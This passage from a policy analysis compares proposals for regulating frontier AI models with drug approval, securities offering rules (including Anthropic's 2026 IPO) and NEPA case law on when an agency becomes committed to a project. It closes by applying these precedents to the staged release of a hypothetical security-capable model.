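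A large drug trial answers a known question, such as how many patients had a heart attack. A model's score on biology questions is weaker evidence, since someone still has to judge whether the score means that a novice could make a weapon. Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, similarly warned about relying on these tests alone, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

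The third difficulty is that the risks can spread. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and a drug that fails in trials usually sits unused in a laboratory. But a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and run it elsewhere, and a developer in a country without an approval rule could release a similar one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some approvals should come before training. They also think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs.

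They do not conclude that approval is impossible, but they suggest several conditions that would make it workable.

| Condition | Why drug regulators can meet it | What could help with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product | The law defines a new drug, and its molecule does not change | A rule on which modifications create a new model |
| Measurable harms | Doctors have studied the main side effects for decades | Standard tests, and records of real incidents |
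| Visible testing | Companies, hospitals and the FDA all keep records of trials | Access for government or independent testers |
| Detectable violations | Doctors, insurers and police notice many illegal products | Reports from data centers about very large training runs |
| A manageable number of companies | Developing a drug is expensive, and companies have staff who deal with regulators | High training costs, if they continue to limit the field |

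Lighter rules could help to meet these conditions. The United States regulated medicines for more than 30 years before it required any premarket review, and it learned from inspections and disasters during that time. Carpenter and Ezell expect AI regulators to learn in a similar way from registration, reporting and incident records. They also acknowledge a weakness in this plan, which is that the worst AI harms might happen before regulators learn these lessons, and a country might not be able to recover from them.

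### The cost of delay

Opponents of approval requirements argue that caution also kills people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could buy it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of American deaths a year. Officials take the blame when an approved drug harms someone, but few people notice the patients who died while waiting. On this view, the same thing could happen if a regulator held back an AI model that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases or finds security flaws in hospital computers.

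The essay also compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model may stay in use. That comparison overstates the wait for the FDA, whose review usually takes about a year or less. But the FDA's standards also determine how long the trials take, and Carpenter and Ezell agree that most of the cost of approval comes from the required experiments rather than the decision. Even the FDA's ten-month review would use up most of the model's useful life. An AI regulator would have to work much faster, probably with tests prepared before the application arrived.

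Supporters of approval reply that without it nobody has to produce the evidence. The argument about delay also depends on that evidence, because estimating how many lives a delayed model would have saved requires measuring how well it works. AI Now points out that companies rarely have to prove the benefits they claim for AI. Drug approval makes a company show both the benefits and the harms, so that a regulator can compare them.

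Lawmakers could require the tests without giving anyone the power to refuse approval. President Biden's 2023 order on AI did this in part, by making developers report certain results to the government. Such a rule would avoid most of the delay, but developers would have less reason to do the tests well. When a product needs approval, a weak study can keep it off the market, and a company that annoys the FDA will need its approval again for the next drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of 85 studies. This suggests that companies feel less urgency to produce promised evidence once sales begin, though follow-up studies can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the FDA's power to refuse approval.

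Critics also say that approval favors large companies, which have the money for lawyers and long waits. Dunlop told Hendrix that the cost of training may already limit the field to a few rich developers. Stein cited an estimate that the EU's rules would add less than 2 percent to the cost of the largest models. That estimate is for rules much lighter than the approval system he proposed, so it does not resolve the objection. A threshold that exempts cheaper models would better protect most small developers.

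Another objection is constitutional. The essay argues that AI models produce speech, and that requiring a company to get permission to release one resembles censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. AI Now also listed the First Amendment among the unsolved problems. Courts have not yet tested the question because there is no approval law for AI models.

### What followed

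By July 2024, AI Now thought that any form of approval before sale was a distant prospect for AI. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, opposed strict regulation. The idea returned unexpectedly in spring 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that advanced models should be "proven safe" before release, like an FDA drug.

The executive order the White House then drafted contained no such requirement. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that companies would have volunteered to give the government access to their models for 90 days before launch, and that a clause ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump postponed the signing on May 21 anyway, saying the order could have been "a blocker." The version he issued on June 2 asked for up to 30 days of voluntary access and again ruled out licensing, according to CyberScoop's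 *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. A month later, the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, repeated that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Görgen also objected to the plan's secrecy. The draft gave the testing to the National Security Agency, which would have kept its results classified. The FDA works under public rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. If the government tested models in secret and then allowed their release, customers would know that a model had passed but not what the testers had found.

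Congress has since considered letting the government stop dangerous models, which is different from requiring approval. Senate negotiators want to let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The FRONTIER Act in the House would let officials halt the deployment of dangerous models. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require models to pass evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Lawmakers had passed none of these proposals by mid-October 2026.

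Anthropic's draft bill would create a narrow version of such a power. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers would have to test their models and let independent evaluators examine them. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

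Anthropic's draft bill would therefore produce some of the evidence that drug approval produces, but poor evidence would put the government at a disadvantage instead of the company. A drug company with a weak trial cannot sell its drug, whereas an AI developer with weak tests could still release its model, and the government would have less evidence to show the judge.

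## How does securities law tie disclosure to the moment of sale?

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must publish its disclosure document before anyone can buy, and investors get days or weeks to read it. The state AI laws, by contrast, let developers publish the document and release the product at the same time.

### The three stages of an offering

Section 5 of the Securities Act divides an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, into three stages. The first ends when the company files its registration statement with the SEC, and the second when that statement becomes effective.

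| Stage | What the company may do | What an investor may do | Anthropic's IPO in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filing | Prepare the registration statement, but not offer shares to the general public | Wait | Until October 26 |
| Between filing and effectiveness | Offer the shares, but not sell them | Read, ask questions and say how many shares they might buy | October 26 to November 18 |
| After effectiveness | Accept orders and deliver the shares | Buy or decline | From November 18 |

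In the middle stage, a company can try to persuade investors but cannot commit them to buy. Its executives present the business at a series of meetings called a road show. The underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, ask investors how many shares they want and at what price. An investor who asks for 1,000 shares at up to $75 each can still withdraw, because the banks cannot accept the order until the registration statement takes effect. Separate limits on publicity also apply.

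### How Anthropic sold its shares

Anthropic said on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. SEC staff read such drafts and send written comments, such as a request to explain how the company counts revenue. The company then revises the draft, often several times.

Private review lets a company fix mistakes or abandon the offering without showing its accounts to competitors. But the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) requires the company to publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show. Anthropic (2026) filed publicly on October 26, 21 weeks after announcing the draft, and opened its road show 15 days later, on November 10.

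By then investors could get the preliminary prospectus, a nearly complete disclosure document that lacks the final price. Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. That range valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*.

For offerings by first-time issuers, SEC Rule 15c2-8 requires brokers to send the preliminary prospectus to each expected buyer at least 48 hours before they send a confirmation of sale, the written record of the trade. Because the confirmation can follow the agreement to buy, an investor whom a bank approaches late may have slightly less than 48 hours to decide. Most investors in a large offering have much longer.

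On November 18 the SEC declared the registration statement effective, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share. It also raised the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million. Anthropic announced that the sale closed two days later, after the underwriters exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares. The sale totaled 1.127 billion shares, for about $93.5 billion.

Investors had the registration statement for 23 days and a price range for eight days before they could commit to buying. Many were not professionals. Up to 20 percent of the shares could go to individuals, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

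A buyer in November could read Anthropic's corrected document but could not tell which parts the SEC staff had questioned. The staff publishes its comment letters and the company's answers no earlier than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements*. For Anthropic, that meant mid-December at the earliest.

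### Rule 159: what the buyer knew when agreeing

Investors usually agree to buy before the final prospectus, which includes the price, exists. In its pricing announcement, Anthropic told investors that they could request copies "when available". A seller could once hope that a warning in this document would protect it from lawsuits, even though the buyer had already agreed to the purchase.

The SEC closed off that defense in 2005 with Rule 159, which covers claims that a seller used a misleading prospectus or misleading oral statements. In judging such a claim, a court ignores anything the buyer received only after the contract of sale, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Information available to purchaser at time of contract of sale*. A buyer who already knew the truth cannot claim to have been misled, but FindLaw's *Information available to purchaser at time of contract of sale* confirms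 that this knowledge must date from the time of the sale.

Suppose a preliminary prospectus leaves out a serious lawsuit, an investor agrees to buy on Wednesday evening, and the final prospectus describes the lawsuit on Friday. A court would treat the investor as not having known about it. To avoid this, underwriters now send investors the price and any important corrections before accepting their orders. In Anthropic's case, they told investors who had expected to pay at most $78 that the price was $83.

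None of the three state AI laws has an equivalent rule. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not specify whether a later correction counts in the developer's favor. A developer could add a warning to its system card a week after launch and point to the complete version if someone complained. Under a rule like Rule 159, a court would look at the version that customers could read when they first got access. Subscriptions would complicate this, because a customer who renews after the correction has arguably bought the service again with full information.

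### The 20-day rule

A registration statement can also take effect without any action by the SEC. Under Section 8(a) of the Securities Act, it becomes effective automatically 20 calendar days after filing, as The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Operations During Federal Government Shutdown* explains. Congress ended this kind of automatic clearance for drugs in 1962.

Companies going public almost always give up the right to have their registration statement take effect automatically. They put a sentence on its cover, called a delaying amendment, that keeps it from taking effect until the SEC declares it effective. *Corp Fin's Updated Shutdown Guidance* (2025) describes this as the normal practice under Rule 473.

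Companies wait for the SEC to declare a registration statement effective mainly because they want to set the price on the last evening before the sale, once they know how many shares investors want. Rule 430A lets a company leave the price out of the statement, but normally only if the SEC declares the statement effective (Ropes & Gray, 2025). Otherwise the company would have to file an amendment with the price and wait another 20 days, during which the market could fall. Companies also prefer to settle the staff's questions first, because an investor who later sues could point to a problem that the SEC had raised and the company had ignored.

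The 20-day rule became useful again during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, which lasted 43 days, until November 12. Companies filed more than 900 registration statements in that time, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025). The SEC had almost no staff at work to review them and could not declare them effective.

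On October 9, SEC staff relaxed the pricing rule. A company could omit both the delaying amendment and the price, and its registration statement would take effect after 20 days, as Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025) explains. The staff promised not to recommend enforcement action over the missing price. Some companies used this route, and after reopening, the SEC let the 20 days run out for filings already under way, according to Winston & Strawn's *Back in Business*.

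Investors kept some protection. According to LexBlog, Nasdaq said it would list a company without a declaration of effectiveness only if the company had cleared the SEC's comments, so the route suited companies that had nearly finished SEC review when the shutdown began. Companies also remained liable for false or misleading statements. If a company had not finished the review, investors still had the 20 days to read its filing, but nobody at the SEC was asking the questions they might miss.

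A partial government shutdown on January 31, 2026 again left the SEC unable to declare registration statements effective, according to Deloitte's *SEC Updates FAQs Related to U.S. Government Shutdown* (2026). The law firm SRFC reports that in May the SEC proposed making delay automatic unless a company chooses the 20-day route, which would remove the need for the cover sentence. The SEC might issue final rules for its current proposals in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

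### Time to read an AI system card

If securities law allowed publication "concurrently" with the sale, as SB 53 does, Anthropic could have kept its registration statement private until November 18 and published it the minute banks began accepting orders. Investors would have had to buy without reading it or miss the offering.

Anthropic also released new models during its IPO, so outside readers were reviewing its registration statement and system cards in the same weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, published a long analysis of the registration statement on October 28, two days after the filing. Investors then had three weeks to read his criticisms before they could buy. On November 9, Anthropic released two versions of one new model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz reviewed the system card on November 11 in *Fable and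 Mythos 5.2* (2026), but customers had already been using the model for two days.

An AI law could borrow the preliminary prospectus by requiring a preliminary system card, perhaps 15 days before launch. Developers would object that they keep testing until launch. Securities law handles a similar problem by letting companies leave the price blank, and a preliminary card could likewise omit final performance scores but include the risk assessment. A developer could also send a regulator earlier drafts in confidence. A 15-day wait would take up perhaps 3 to 5 percent of a model's useful life, and rivals would learn about the product early.

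Ordinary customers may have less need than investors for time to read disclosures before buying. A subscriber who dislikes what the system card says can cancel next month, while an investor who overpaid for shares may have to sell at a loss. A hospital or bank that builds software around a model has more to lose from a bad choice than a subscriber does, so it would benefit more from reading the card first.

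### People who never buy the product

The larger problem is that a buyer's right to decline does not protect bystanders. An investor who distrusts a prospectus can decline to buy and lose nothing if the company fails, but a hospital that refuses to use a model is no safer from criminals who use it.

Disclosure can even lead some buyers to choose a more dangerous product. No honest investor wants a company with hidden debts, but a criminal may prefer the AI model with the weakest safeguards, and a detailed system card could help them identify it. This is one reason the state laws allow redactions.

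Professional investors who read the prospectus offer less for a risky company, which lowers the price for investors who never read it. Large business customers might put similar pressure on AI developers, but mainly over faults that cost them money, such as leaked data or wrong answers. They have little financial reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to terrorists.

The same limit affects what goes into a prospectus, where information is legally material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing did mention misuse, loss of control, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption as dangers of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. He worries more about such risks than most investors do, but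 the brief treatment he describes is consistent with the document's purpose. A company has to tell investors about a possible disaster because it could wipe out the value of their shares, and it can satisfy them without explaining how likely the disaster is to kill other people.

Ilan Strauss and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2025) think securities law's focus on investors is an advantage. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, they argue that the risks worth reporting come from commercial competition, and that AI "needs a prospectus." Courts and company boards already understand materiality, and the test favors evidence over speculation. Their approach would work well for outages, exaggerated product claims, or dependence on one chip supplier, but badly for the catastrophic risks in SB 53, which the law covers whether or not investors would care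 about them.

A reading period could still help people who are not customers. If a developer disclosed in a system card that a new model was unusually good at finding flaws in a common type of software, a hospital with 15 days' notice could update its computers. Officials could question the developer, and journalists could identify weak evidence. But under the state laws nobody could use what they learned to stop the launch, so the period would be much more useful if some official could act for the people at risk.

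### Registering models with the government

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed a system that gives officials this role. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, develops an idea that she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly put forward in 2023. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with a national registry before deploying them in the country. Her precedents include the registration of securities, cars, pesticides and medical devices.

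The developer would tell the registry how much computing power and data it used, where the data came from and how many parameters the model has. It would also report what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It would not have to run any particular test or meet any safety standard, but it could face penalties for fraud or missing information. Unlike a prospectus, the filing would be confidential. Hadfield wants the government to see what companies are building, because officials cannot write sensible rules for something they know only from voluntary announcements. New York's ownership filing is much narrower.

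Companies that bought a model or its services would also have to check that the model was registered, much as an employer must check that a new worker may legally work. A foreign developer would struggle to sell an unregistered model even if American officials had no direct power over the developer. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield gives the example of one developer reporting a dangerous capability that its rivals have not yet tested for.

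This deals with part of the third-party problem. A hospital would not need to read every system card, because officials could act on its behalf. Customers would enforce the rule without judging the risk themselves. But Hadfield does not set a minimum time between registration and release, so officials might receive the file on launch day and discover a danger only after the model was in use. Secrecy would also keep outside experts from seeing the file, unless a separate law required a public report, which Hadfield would allow.

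Suspension would also work poorly for open-weight models. A business might stop using its downloaded copy, but someone planning a crime would not check the registry. Hadfield considered the open-weight models of the time too small to count as frontier models, and left open whether a business should have to check registration when running a downloaded model for its own purposes.

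## What counts as "before the decision" in environmental review?

A federal agency must study a project's environmental effects before committing to the project, and courts have spent five decades working out when an agency has committed. Drug and securities law can tie disclosure to the first sale, which is easy to identify. An agency's decision often develops through meetings, letters and contracts, so the agency may have committed long before an official signs the final approval. Frontier developers make many of their decisions in the same gradual way.

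NEPA does not cover those developers, since it applies to actions by federal agencies and a private company needs no federal permission to release a model. It is useful as a precedent because of what courts have said about timing.

### When a plan becomes a proposal

The duty to write an EIS applies to "proposals" for major federal actions. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to write one statement on coal mining across the Northern Great Plains. The department had a national coal program and was considering individual mines, but it had no plan for the region, so the Supreme Court held that it did not have to write a regional statement. The Court also rejected an appeals court's attempt to let judges intervene earlier, while an agency was still considering a plan, because the Act does not require the statement to be ready until the agency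 makes a recommendation or report on a proposal.

The Court also requires an agency to consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have combined effects on a region, a rule quoted in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025).

In *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a request to Congress for money is not a proposal that requires an EIS, because the money pays for actions that the agency has already proposed or will propose separately. The Sierra Club had wanted an EIS on a budget that would have cut spending on wildlife refuges. The Court said that if a cut led the agency to change how it ran the refuges, that change might need a statement. It also endorsed starting reviews at the earliest possible time, and said that an agency building its own project should prepare the statement at the "go-no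 go" stage, when it decides whether the project is feasible.

An agency often writes a short environmental assessment before deciding whether to write a full environmental impact statement (EIS). If the assessment shows no significant effects, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and does not write an EIS. Agencies also exempt categories of routine actions. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an official estimate that about 95 percent of reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) used such exemptions and less than 1 percent led to an EIS. Many lawsuits therefore concern whether an agency should have written an EIS at all.

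The agency is still free to choose after the study is finished, as *Strycker's Bay* had established. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) confirmed this in a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State, where mule deer spent the winter. The Supreme Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and said that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd, provided that it had followed the procedure.

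### Signing first and studying later

The clearest example of a late study involves the Makah, a tribe in Washington State with an 1855 treaty right to hunt whales. The tribe stopped hunting them in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. In 1995, after the population recovered, the tribe asked the federal government to help it obtain a quota from the International Whaling Commission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described what followed in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000).

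In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement with the tribe, promising to request the quota once the tribe had explained its need and to help manage the hunt. Nobody had yet prepared an environmental assessment. The agency agreed to write one only in July 1997, after a lawyer for two conservation groups complained, and it published a draft 28 days later. It signed a second agreement with the tribe on October 13, and four days later it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact. The commission approved the quota at a meeting that began the next day.

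The court ruled that the assessment came too late. An agency has to prepare one before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", a phrase taken from the Act's list of what an EIS must contain. NOAA made such a commitment when it signed the first agreement, because withdrawing its support after finding serious harm would have broken the contract. It could have avoided the problem by making its promise conditional on the environmental findings. The judges also doubted that officials who had spent two years helping the tribe could still assess the plan fairly, and ordered a new assessment.

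Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, dissenting, accepted the test but thought NOAA had committed itself to very little. The commission might have refused the quota, and even after it agreed, the tribe could not hunt until the agency had issued further rules. He also thought it wasteful to produce 200 pages of expert analysis for a hunt that might never become possible. On bias, he argued that judges should look for errors in the assessment itself, since an agency usually studies a plan because it already wants to carry it out. He added that if courts punished written evidence of a preference, officials would stop putting their preferences in writing.

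Kleinfeld was right that no whale could die under the 1996 agreement alone. The majority was concerned with a weaker kind of commitment, in which the agency can still change course but has given itself strong reasons not to. Binding commitments and this weaker kind are both common in technology companies. A developer that has promised a model to a large customer by a certain date can still cancel, but its safety staff will know that a bad test result could jeopardize the deal.

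The order for a new assessment also came after the tribe had killed one whale, in May 1999. The second assessment again found no significant impact. Opponents sued again, and the Ninth Circuit required a full EIS in *Anderson v. Evans*. The Makah did not receive federal permission to resume hunting until June 2024, 29 years after they had asked for help.

### Keeping the power to refuse

Courts developed a more exact way to identify the point of commitment in cases about oil leases. When the government leases land for drilling, it often does not know where or whether the company will drill. Officials therefore argued that they could study the effects later, when the company submitted a plan for a particular site.

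In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered leases in a 247,000-acre roadless area of Idaho and Wyoming. About 80 percent of the land was environmentally sensitive, and leases there barred the company from using the surface without specific approval (a "no surface occupancy" term). On another 28,000 acres, the government could impose conditions on drilling but could not forbid it.

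The court held that the second type of lease needed an EIS before the government issued it. By leasing the land, officials agreed to some drilling and road building, and a later study could influence only the details. They did not have to predict unforeseeable effects, however. They could postpone the EIS if they kept the power both to stop all activity until they had seen a specific plan and to reject that plan if its effects were unacceptable.

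The Ninth Circuit's *Conner v. Burford* (1988) applied the same distinction to more than 700 leases covering 1.3 million acres in two Montana forests. A lower court had required an EIS for all of them. The appeals court let the government sell leases without one where it could forbid any use of the surface. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, only 57 leases had that protection for all their land, and about 500 had it for part. For the rest, the government could impose only conditions consistent with producing oil, so it could not have banned drilling altogether.

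The Justice Department thought the ruling was wrong because it treated forest areas that already had roads like untouched ones. It also feared that courts might demand information about future drilling that nobody could have at the leasing stage. Even so, it advised the Supreme Court not to take the case. In a 1987 case, the appeals court for the Rocky Mountain region reached a different result, letting officials lease land without an EIS because the development plans were not yet concrete enough to study.

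An agency can also give up its power to refuse after it has signed the lease, by removing a no-surface-occupancy term. The National Academies point out that this removal may itself require an EIS. The duty would then arise when officials removed the term, even years after the sale. A developer that removed a safeguard from an existing model would be in a similar position.

### Splitting a project into parts

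Agencies can also make a review useless by dividing the project, which lawyers call segmentation. Each part may look harmless on its own, or the first part may make the others hard to refuse.

*Thomas v. Peterson* (9th Cir. 1985) concerned a gravel road that the Forest Service planned to build into the Jersey Jack area of Idaho so that companies could cut timber there. The agency's assessment of the road did not mention the logging. The agency then assessed each timber sale separately and found no significant impact every time. A lower court accepted this, reasoning that a combined study would require "needless speculation" about the logging.

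The appeals court ordered one environmental impact statement (EIS) for both the road and the timber sales. The state highway officials' association, AASHTO, explains in its case summary *Thomas v. Peterson* that the timber could not be taken out without the road, and the Forest Service would not have built the road without the timber. The service wrote in its own letters that the sales depended on the road. Once the road was built, refusing to sell the timber would have wasted the money spent on it. The plaintiffs said the road would cost more than the timber was worth, which made the pressure to sell even greater.

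Public works often do proceed in stages, and courts needed a way to recognize legitimate ones. *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987) concerned the Los Angeles subway. Planners had studied an 18.6-mile line but decided to begin with 4.4 miles when money ran short. Opponents argued that the city should not build the short section without reconsidering the whole. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because passengers could use the 4.4 miles even if nobody ever built the rest. It considered four factors:

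- whether the section has logical end points
- whether it has substantial independent utility, meaning that it would be worth building alone
- whether it leaves open the chance to consider alternatives
- whether it avoids committing federal money to closely related projects

The same court reached the opposite result in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014). A gas company upgraded one pipeline in the northeastern states through four projects in quick succession, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission assessed the third, about 40 miles of new pipe, without considering the other three. The court found that the four projects worked as a single pipeline and depended on each other financially. It told the commission to study their combined effects, but by then the new pipe was already carrying gas.

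In *City of Boston Delegation v. FERC* (2018), the D.C. Circuit explained that its pipeline ruling depended on the commission having the projects before it at the same time, as in *Kleppe*. A company can therefore reduce the risk of a combined review by finishing one project before applying for the next.

### The law since 2023

Congress, the White House and the Supreme Court have all since narrowed or shortened these reviews. Amendments in June 2023 gave agencies two years to finish an EIS and one year for an environmental assessment, although an agency can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant. A project's sponsor can go to court if the agency misses the deadline. An EIS may have at most 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and an assessment at most 75. Citations and appendices do not count, so an agency can move technical material into appendices.

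Under a 2025 budget law, a sponsor can get a faster review by paying 125 percent of its expected cost. The agency must then finish an EIS within a year or an assessment within 180 days. The House had wanted to shield these paid reviews from lawsuits, as Kranz and Perls describe, but Congress dropped that idea.

The detailed rules on timing and segmentation used to come mainly from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that NEPA created. Its regulations applied across the government from 1978. According to the law firm Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), the D.C. Circuit said in November 2024 that the council had no authority to issue binding rules, and President Trump told it in January 2025 to propose withdrawing its regulations. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took effect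 on April 11, 2025, and the council made it final in January 2026.

Each agency now relies mainly on its own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Many agencies replaced theirs in the summer of 2025, often moving material from binding regulations into handbooks, which they can change more easily. The council still advises agencies. In September 2025, it issued guidance telling them to consider only the "proposed action at hand" and not the effects of separate projects, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

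The repeal removed the definition of connected actions that decided *Thomas*. It also removed a general rule that barred agencies, during a review, from taking steps that would harm the environment or limit their choice of alternatives. An agency now has such a rule only if its own procedures contain one. The Act still requires an EIS to list irreversible commitments, but since 2023 only those of federal resources. Opponents of a project can still cite the court decisions on commitment and segmentation, but with less support from written rules.

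The Supreme Court made environmental reviews harder to challenge in court in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, completed an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages in 2021 and approved the line. The D.C. Circuit overturned the approval, partly because the board had not fully analyzed the extra drilling in the basin and the refining at the oil's destination.

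All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the board did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, also told judges to respect an agency's choices about the length, content and detail of its study. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes his guiding principle as "Deference." Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result more narrowly, reasoning that the board did not need to study harm from the oil the railway would carry because it had no power to reject the railway over that harm.

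Kranz and Perls, of Harvard's environmental law program, warn that the decision makes it harder to tell a separate project from an illegally divided one. Judges will now usually accept an agency's own view of where a project ends. The Court assumed that other agencies would review the drilling and refining, but they may not if Congress or the agencies exempt more projects. An agency may still choose to study more than the minimum, and the decision kept the older requirement to take a "hard look" at the effects of its own project.

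### One AI model, from training to open weights

Suppose a company plans a model that it expects to be unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Its own engineers will use the model for a month, and then 20 security firms will get a limited preview. The company will then sell access to everyone and, a year later, publish the parameters.

Before a training run starts, the company can still change the size of the model or the data, or cancel the project. Afterwards it has spent the money and electricity, but it can keep the model switched off or delete it. A contract may commit the company more firmly than the run does. If it has promised the model to a cloud provider by a fixed date, and the promise isn't conditional on the test results, it is in NOAA's position in 1996. Before the run, the company cannot know exactly what the model will be able to do, just as the government argued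 that it could not yet know the effects of the oil leases. By the reasoning in *Peterson*, a full assessment can wait as long as the company remains free to refuse every later step.

A company that uses a model internally can withdraw it from its engineers at any time. It will have more trouble removing model-written code from all its products, or undoing the model's influence on a successor it helped build. A thief could also have copied the parameters.

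Whether the company can reverse the limited preview depends on its contracts with the 20 firms. If it can cut off access for any reason, it resembles a government that has leased land without giving up control of the surface. If it has sold a year's access and can impose only reasonable limits, it has already committed itself, and a later study could change only those limits. Either way, it cannot take back the lists of flaws the firms have already found, which they may use to repair software or lose to a hacker.

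Once a company sells access to a model, it can still legally restrict or withdraw the model. But thousands of businesses may have built products that would break if it were switched off, so the company has strong reasons to keep it running. Some customers will also have saved the model's answers and may use them to train their own models.

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, and users can retrain it to remove the safeguards that worked on the company's own computers.

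A separate review at each step could make every step look acceptable.

| Step | What a separate review might find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The model is not available to anyone outside | Contracts that make a later refusal expensive |
| Internal use | Only employees use it, under supervision | Effects that continue through code and later models |
| Limited preview | The 20 chosen firms behaved responsibly | What thousands of unchecked customers would do |
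| Paid access | The safeguards blocked most harmful requests | Whether the safeguards would survive publication |
| Open weights | Little extra risk, because anyone can already buy access | The loss of the safeguards and of the power to withdraw |

Every finding in the table could be true, but the last is the most misleading because it compares the new step only with the previous one. A reviewer who had considered open publication at the start would have compared it with not releasing the model and asked for stronger evidence.

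The independent-utility test helps decide which steps belong together. The preview might pass, because helping 20 security firms fix software is worthwhile even if the company never sells the model to anyone else. The training run probably fails, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model they did not intend to use or sell. Like the Idaho road, it makes sense only with the steps that follow. The company could therefore write one assessment covering every step it already plans, and update it before each step. A reasonable limit, based on *Kleppe*, is that the company would not have to assess an open release it had only discussed.

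Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the company would owe its transparency report by the preview or the start of paid access. Read literally, the law requires no second report when the company publishes the parameters of the same unmodified model, even though that is the only step it cannot undo at all. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a separate report for open-weight release.

A law that copied NEPA as courts now read it would have a different gap, because it might not cover misuse by customers. The main danger in this example is that a customer will use the model to attack someone, and a developer could argue that the attack is a third party's separate project, like the drilling in Utah. Sotomayor's reasoning would suit AI better because it depends on whether the decision maker has the power to refuse the step over the harm, and a developer has that power. An AI law would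 have to say explicitly that the assessment covers misuse by others.

### Impact statements for AI, and the cost of writing them

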